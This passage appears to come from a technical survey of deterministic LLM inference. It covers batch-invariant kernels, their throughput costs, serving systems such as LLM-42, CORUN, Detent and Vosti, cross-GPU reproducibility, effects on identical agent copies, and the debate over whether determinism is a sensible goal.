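### Why engineers want repeatable answers

A developer who changes a program and reruns its tests needs to know whether a new answer comes from the change or from rounding. Cooper and colleagues add that firms in finance, healthcare and law may have to reproduce a model's exact answer for an auditor. Repeatable results also help with debugging. Gond and colleagues point out that some faults appear only when the server batches requests in a particular way, and such faults are hard to study if they don't recur on the next run.

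In 2024, Atil and colleagues measured test scores over repeated runs. Zhao and colleagues cite that work for gaps of up to 70 percent between the best and worst available results. Rounding may not explain all of a gap that large, but much smaller gaps can hide a real difference between two models.

Reinforcement learning gave developers another reason. In this kind of training, a model writes many answers, a program scores them, and an update to the weights makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually generate the answers with a fast serving program and calculate the update with separate training software. Zhang and colleagues write a simple version of the update as

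$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \mu\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{sampler}}(\theta)}\bigl[R(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{learner}}(a,\theta)\bigr],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mu$ for the size of the step, $a$ for an answer and $R(a)$ for its score. The method assumes that $\pi_{\text{sampler}}$ and $\pi_{\text{learner}}$, the probabilities in the two programs, are the same. The weights are equal, but the kernels differ and often the number of GPUs does too. The training software therefore learns from answers that its own version of the model would have written slightly more or less often.

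Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that on Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training software reproduced the serving program's probabilities bit for bit on only 1.0 to 47.7 percent of tokens. They then tried a training recipe that other researchers had seen collapse in BF16. With ordinary software, the average reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and the success rate on AIME 2024 dropped from 29.2 to 8.5 percent. When the training and serving programs used the same arithmetic, the reward reached 0.843 and training was still stable at step 600. The comparison used a small model and a recipe known to be fragile, so such collapses may be uncommon, but rounding can evidently cause them.

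### Batch-invariant kernels

Along with its Feynman experiment, Thinking Machines published replacements for the three kinds of kernel whose reduction order depends on the batch. Zhang and colleagues explain that these kernels divide work between tokens and avoid letting the batch affect how one token's sum is split.

1. In normalization, one processing unit handles the whole row of numbers for a token, so no other unit contributes to the sum.
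2. In matrix multiplication, each unit takes a block of outputs and adds up all $K$ products for them itself. The kernel never uses Split-K, and it keeps one block size for every batch.
3. In attention, a long text has too many stored keys and values to leave to one unit. The kernel still cuts them into stretches, but it fixes the length of a stretch instead of the number of stretches.

If each stretch is 256 tokens long, for example, a 1,000-token text always has three full stretches and one of 232 tokens, however busy the server is.

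The fixed order need not be the most accurate. It only has to be the same every time.

### The price of a fixed order

A kernel that must use the same order for every batch cannot use the fastest order for each. Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. Cooper and colleagues cite about 20 percent for Thinking Machines' matrix multiplication. Gond and colleagues timed the same kernels on a matrix from Llama-3.1-8B and got at most 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for NVIDIA's cuBLAS, a loss of 63 percent. In the worst case Zhao and colleagues tested, a batch-invariant multiplication took 36.2 times as long as the standard one. *EigenAI* reports 95 to 98 percent of cuBLAS's speed for its own deterministic kernels.

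Much of the spread comes from matrix shapes and code quality. The loss is greatest when the sums are long and the output is small, which is where Split-K helps. Gond and colleagues note that the kernels they tested lacked Split-K and did not use some newer GPU features.

Zhao and colleagues timed a complete decode step for 32 requests on Qwen3-235B. It took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels and 88.4 with batch-invariant ones. Matrix multiplications accounted for most of the extra time, while attention added 14 milliseconds and normalization added 0.2.

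When one request needs a deterministic answer, the whole batch slows down, including requests whose senders do not care about repeatability. Gond and colleagues measured a server generating 845 tokens per second for ten requests. Adding an eleventh ordinary request raised the total to 931, but when the eleventh needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to switch to the slow kernels and the total fell to 415.

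### Adoption in vLLM, SGLang and DeepSeek-V4

Software libraries have long offered deterministic modes, but with narrow guarantees. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes two. Intel's mathematics library returns the same bits only if the program, the type of processor instruction and the number of threads stay the same. PyTorch's deterministic mode replaces unpredictable operations with deterministic ones, or stops with an error if it has no replacement, and its guarantee holds only within one release on one platform. An operation that is deterministic in this sense can still return different bits for the same request when the batch is larger.

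The newer kernels address that problem, and Qin and colleagues note that they went from a blog post to production software in less than a year. vLLM now has a batch-invariant mode and SGLang a deterministic mode, both off by default. According to Xin and colleagues, both modes use one conservative kernel for each operation, leave attention unsplit, add results from different GPUs in a fixed tree, and use a single setting for mixture-of-experts layers.

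The Chinese company DeepSeek built batch invariance into its own model instead of offering it as an optional mode. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels used throughout training and serving, so that the results for a token are bitwise identical in both. DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own matrix library and stopped using Split-K in most places. It reports that other improvements made up for the lost speed in most major cases.

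Attention needed a more complex solution. If each text goes to a single processing unit, a GPU with 100 units needs two rounds for a batch of 110 texts, and 90 units sit idle in the second. DeepSeek therefore wrote two kernels. One gives each text to a single unit and handles the full rounds. The other spreads each text over several units to finish the last, partly filled round sooner, and it adds the numbers in the same order as the first kernel. The server can switch between them without changing any bit of the output, and DeepSeek calls the remaining overhead negligible.

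DeepSeek also removed atomic additions from the backward pass, the part of training that calculates how to change the weights. Each processing unit writes to its own storage area, and the program adds up the stored values in a fixed order. When a training run goes wrong, for instance with a sudden jump in error, engineers can repeat it exactly and look for the numerical cause.

### Equal results on one GPU or eight

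Batch-invariant kernels do not help when the number of GPUs changes, because tensor parallelism splits the sums across GPUs. Zhang and colleagues found that this change alone shifted Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 by more than 4 percentage points. Reinforcement learning often involves such a change, because the serving program splits each layer across several GPUs and the training software does not.

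Their solution is a binary tree of additions that stays the same however many GPUs share the work. The partial products are the leaves. The kernel adds neighbouring leaves in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, until one total remains. Each GPU computes its own subtree, and the GPUs combine their results along the upper branches.

The row 200, 56, 1, 1, whose left-to-right sum depended on the number of GPUs, shows why this works. On one GPU, the tree computes $(200+56)+(1+1) = 256+2 = 258$. With two GPUs, one computes 256 and the other 2, and adding these gives 258. Four GPUs hold one number each and add them in pairs first, so the total is again 258.

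Zhang and colleagues combined these tree-based kernels with batch-invariant ones. The serving program and the training software then produced exactly the same probabilities, even with different numbers of GPUs.

### Generating first and checking afterwards

Gond and colleagues observed in LLM-42 (January 2026) that two runs usually agree on the next token if all their earlier tokens match. A server can therefore generate text with its fast, noisy kernels and correct the occasional flipped token.

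1. The server processes the prompt without mixing it arbitrarily with other prompts, so the first token of the answer is always the same.
2. It generates several more tokens in ordinary batches and holds them back from the user.
3. The same model recomputes these tokens in a single pass that always has the same shape. The kernels therefore use the same reduction order on every run, and this pass defines the correct answer.
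4. The server releases the tokens that match. At the first mismatch it keeps the token from the checking pass, discards everything after it and resumes from there.
5. The keys and values from the checking pass replace the noisy ones, so that no hidden difference carries over into later tokens.

Each check yields at least one new token, so the text always advances. Checking many tokens at once is more efficient per token but wastes more work after a mismatch. The server had to recompute 6.8 percent of tokens with 32 tokens per check and 46.4 percent with 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check short stretches from several requests together.

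LLM-42 makes determinism optional for each request. In the example with eleven requests, one of which needed a deterministic answer, the server generated 911 tokens per second, more than twice as many as SGLang's deterministic mode did.

LLM-42's speed advantage shrinks as more requests need determinism. When every request needed it, Gond and colleagues still found LLM-42 faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one offline workload, but Zhao and colleagues found it slower than batch-invariant kernels. The two groups used different models and software, and SGLang's deterministic mode had improved in the meantime. Xin and colleagues report that this mode runs 1.76 times as fast on a 2026 version of SGLang as on the older version that LLM-42 used.

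Mixture-of-experts models also produce more mismatches. Zhao and colleagues measured discarded tokens at 24 percent for Qwen3-32B, a dense model, and 45 percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Changes in which experts are selected are a plausible cause.

### Padding every batch to one shape

Zhao and colleagues' system, CORUN, keeps the fast kernels and controls the batches they receive. Most standard kernels are position-invariant, so a request's results are bitwise identical in any slot as long as the batch shape stays the same. CORUN processes each prompt by itself. During decode, it pads every batch to 256 slots with dummy entries, even if only a few requests are active. For the two operations that are not position-invariant, it adds results from different GPUs in a fixed tree and turns off Split-KV during decode.

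The decode step that took 88.4 milliseconds with batch-invariant kernels took 32.6 milliseconds with CORUN. Across three large models and several workloads, CORUN's throughput was 15 to 324 percent higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

Padding works best when most slots hold real requests. With a single active request, CORUN became slower than the batch-invariant mode once the batch had more than 64 slots. Handling prompts one at a time also makes short requests wait behind long ones. The design suits large jobs such as evaluations and reinforcement learning better than a chat service with unpredictable traffic.

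### Fixing the choice of kernel

Xin and colleagues noticed in November 2026 that many fast kernels already produce the same bits for a request in every batch. The noise still occurs because the serving program chooses kernels and their settings based on the batch.

It's hard to tell from the code whether two kernel settings will give identical results. In one model, two settings of an attention kernel produced different results for 31 of 32 tokens. In another, 18 settings of a mixture-of-experts kernel all agreed bit for bit with the one that SGLang's deterministic mode uses. The Detent system therefore doesn't rely on different kernels agreeing. Engineers write the rules for choosing kernels as a small program. A solver finds the smallest set of values in that program that must stay constant so that the batch doesn't affect the choice. A tuning program then picks the fastest constants for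 a sample of the expected traffic, and the server uses them whatever the load.

On Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving. The built-in deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long, although the largest ratios come from tests where requests arrived faster than the deterministic mode could handle. Detent's speed depends on the traffic forecast. In the worst mismatch, settings tuned for one workload took 4.17 times as long on another as the right settings would have.

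The same tests show how much load alone changes an ordinary server's output. Xin and colleagues sent 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load, using greedy decoding. Qwen's text changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33. Llama's text changed on 484 problems and its final answer on 16.

### A definition of deterministic inference

Until September 2026, nobody had written down exactly what a deterministic server has to guarantee. Qin and colleagues supply a definition with Vosti, a serving program that they built to satisfy it. Fix a configuration, meaning the weights, the number formats, the hardware and the parts of the software that affect the numbers. For a request $r$ in a run $T$ of the server, let $\text{view}_r(T)$ be the sequence of logits and tokens that the request produces. The server is deterministic if, for any two requests in any two runs,

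$$\text{prompt}_1 = \text{prompt}_2 \;\text{ and }\; \text{sampler}_1 = \text{sampler}_2$$

together imply

$$\text{view}_{r_1}(T_1) \preceq \text{view}_{r_2}(T_2) \quad\text{or}\quad \text{view}_{r_2}(T_2) \preceq \text{view}_{r_1}(T_1).$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means that one sequence is the beginning of the other or equal to it, which allows for a run that stops early. The sampler state includes the position in the random sequence, and logits count as equal only if every bit matches. The view leaves out the request's identifier, its slot in the batch and the times when the server processed it.

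This requires more than batch invariance. The output must also stay identical to the bit when the server cuts a prompt into different chunks, reuses a cached prefix, or processes a token in prefill one time and in decode another. Qin and colleagues tested all four kinds of variation with two attention programs, FlashAttention-3 (FA3) and one written in the GPU language Triton.

With Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four production deterministic set-ups produced equal logits in every comparison. The fourth, SGLang with Triton, did so in all the batch and chunk tests but in only 3 of 384 comparisons between prefill and decode. Gemma-3-4B gave much worse results, and the table shows how many of its comparisons produced equal logits.

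| Software | Different batches | Different chunks | Prefill and decode | Cached prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, default | 81 of 296 | 42 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 2 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
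| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

Some of Gemma's layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. FA3 uses a length limit for the whole batch to determine whether to apply the window, and that choice also affects how it tiles the calculation. A long text from another user can therefore change the bits in a short text's results. Differences in the logits usually don't change the tokens, and Qin and colleagues stress that a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean a mode fails at its intended purpose. But an operator who turns on a deterministic mode can't assume it removes all the noise for every model.

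Vosti's results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models. It uses the same kernel settings regardless of load and reuses cached results only after checking that they belong to exactly the same tokens. Qin and colleagues also proved by computer that the server's scheduling and caching cannot alter a request's logits, and a separate program checked the kernels. The proof has about 65,000 lines, compared with 14,000 for the software it covers, and it assumes that the compiler and GPU work as expected.

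Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode. Vosti runs on a single GPU and does not yet support mixture-of-experts models. Determinism also does not make an answer correct, since a server that always returned the first token in the vocabulary would be deterministic.

### Agreement between types of GPU

All of these systems keep the type of GPU fixed. In September 2026, Cooper and colleagues presented ReproFuse, which makes matrix multiplications give the same results on an A100, an L40S and an H100. It avoids tensor cores, whose internal rounding varies between generations, and uses an ordinary multiply-and-add instruction whose rounding follows a published standard. It reads the weights in BF16, expands them to FP32 inside the processor and splits each sum into parts based only on the dimensions of the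 matrices.

Greater precision alone would not have eliminated flips. Cooper and colleagues found that the share of token positions with a margin below a small value $x$ is roughly proportional to $x$. Reducing the noise to a tenth therefore cuts the number of flips only to about a tenth.

In eleven of twelve combinations of model and test, ReproFuse produced identical texts on all three types of GPU. In the twelfth, the texts differed on one problem. Cooper and colleagues traced the difference to the H100's attention kernel, which ReproFuse does not replace. The logits matched less often than the texts. The gap between the two highest logits was bitwise equal on the A100 and the L40S at 98.4 percent of positions, but on the A100 and the H100 at only 9.6 percent.

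Without tensor cores, an expensive GPU loses so much of its computing power that most layers ran faster on the L40S than on the H100. Updates can also bring differences back. Cankaya found that major updates to the kernel library changed a model's intermediate values by 1 to 5 percent, while minor firmware changes did not affect the results.

### What happens to identical copies

Two identical copies are two requests with equal prompts. If their sampler states are also equal, then under Qin and colleagues' definition they must produce the same tokens for as long as both keep writing. The lockstep argument then applies in full, and $P_{\text{task}}$, the probability that the copies take different tasks, is zero because $P_{\text{text}}$ and $q^*$ are both zero.

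Waiting does not make the copies diverge, because the definition covers requests sent at different times and processed in different batches. The copies still have different identifiers on the server, but under the definition these must not affect the output.

If a team's agents share a prompt and noise makes them diverge often enough to keep a job moving, the job could stall unexpectedly after the operator turns on a deterministic mode. It could also stall after a change of model, since the production modes leave much more noise in Gemma than in Llama.

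Deterministic inference also makes a shared seed more harmful. On an ordinary server, copies that share a seed usually produce different texts eventually because of rounding differences, but on a deterministic server their texts stay identical to the end.

Copies can still diverge if their configurations differ. For example, two Detent servers tuned for different traffic may add numbers in different orders. A lock also still separates copies, because the definition doesn't require their answers to match when their prompts differ.

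An operator can restore the difference deliberately by changing either of the two things that the definition requires to be equal. One is the sampler state. Xin and colleagues write a server's output as

$$y = F(x, s;\, M, D, T;\, B),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $s$ the seed, $M$ the model, $D$ the deployment, $T$ the fixed kernel settings and $B$ the state of the batch. On a batch-invariant server, $B$ has no effect. Copies with seeds $s_1$ and $s_2$ can therefore write different answers, and anyone with the same set-up can reproduce both. Xin and colleagues replayed 512 answers sampled at temperature 1 in different batches and with different cached prefixes, and all of them matched bit for bit.

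Different seeds can make copies diverge only above temperature 0, and they do not guarantee different tasks. But on a deterministic server, an operator could test several pairs of seeds in advance and keep one that leads to different tasks, which is not possible with numerical noise. That pair would separate the copies every time they ran with the same prompt and configuration.

The serving program must also keep one request's random draws independent of the settings of other requests in the batch. Xin and colleagues found that seeded answers changed in SGLang's deterministic mode in all 20 tests where another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p, a setting that limits sampling to the most likely tokens. Copies with different seeds could still diverge in this mode, but an engineer might not be able to reproduce what they did.

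An operator can also change the prompt, giving each copy a label such as "agent 1" or "agent 2" and a rule for dividing the tasks. This works even with greedy decoding. The division of work doesn't depend on chance, so a rerun reproduces it if the environment behaves the same way.

### The case against determinism

Joshi and colleagues argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that determinism is the wrong goal for language models. A model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and they think reducing these to one fixed answer per prompt hides most of what the model can do. They report four kinds of harm.

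1. A test with one answer per question can make a model look reliable on a familiar wording although it often fails on paraphrases. It can also miss abilities that show up only in some of the model's answers.
2. Some abilities improve sharply as models get larger when researchers sample many answers, but the improvement disappears from the scores under greedy decoding.
3. Some methods improve reasoning by sampling several lines of argument and taking a vote. If every line is the same, the vote adds nothing.
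4. Rare dangerous answers may never appear in a deterministic safety test. And once an attacker finds a prompt that produces one, it will work every time.

These are good reasons to sample many answers, but they count against greedy decoding and single-answer tests more than against deterministic kernels. A tester who wants a thousand different answers can use a thousand seeds on a deterministic server. If one answer is dangerous, the tester can reproduce it from its seed and check whether a later change has fixed the problem.

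Joshi and colleagues distinguish intentional sampling from numerical noise. Among other goals, they recommend a stable distribution of answers, in which variation reflects the model's uncertainty and not "uncontrolled numeric noise". Batch-invariant kernels help by keeping the probabilities the same regardless of traffic.

Noise would also be a poor substitute for sampling. Rounding could cause the first split in the Feynman answers only if the two continuations had nearly equal scores, so sampling at temperature 1 would have chosen them about equally often. With greedy decoding and noise, the answers split 992 to 8. Those frequencies depended on the server's batches and are a poor measure of the model's uncertainty.

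The objection that determinism slows inference is harder to dismiss. Gond and colleagues point out that creative work gains nothing from repeatability, yet a server-wide deterministic mode slows it down along with everything else. Judging by Detent's figures, the slowdown can be small on a well-tuned server. LLM-42 avoids most of it when few requests need determinism.

The danger of a repeatable attack also depends on how the provider sets up sampling. With greedy decoding, or if customers can choose the seed, an attack that succeeds once can succeed every time. A provider can instead sample with a new seed for every request and keep the seeds in a private log, so that attackers see varied answers, as they do now, but the provider can still replay any of them.
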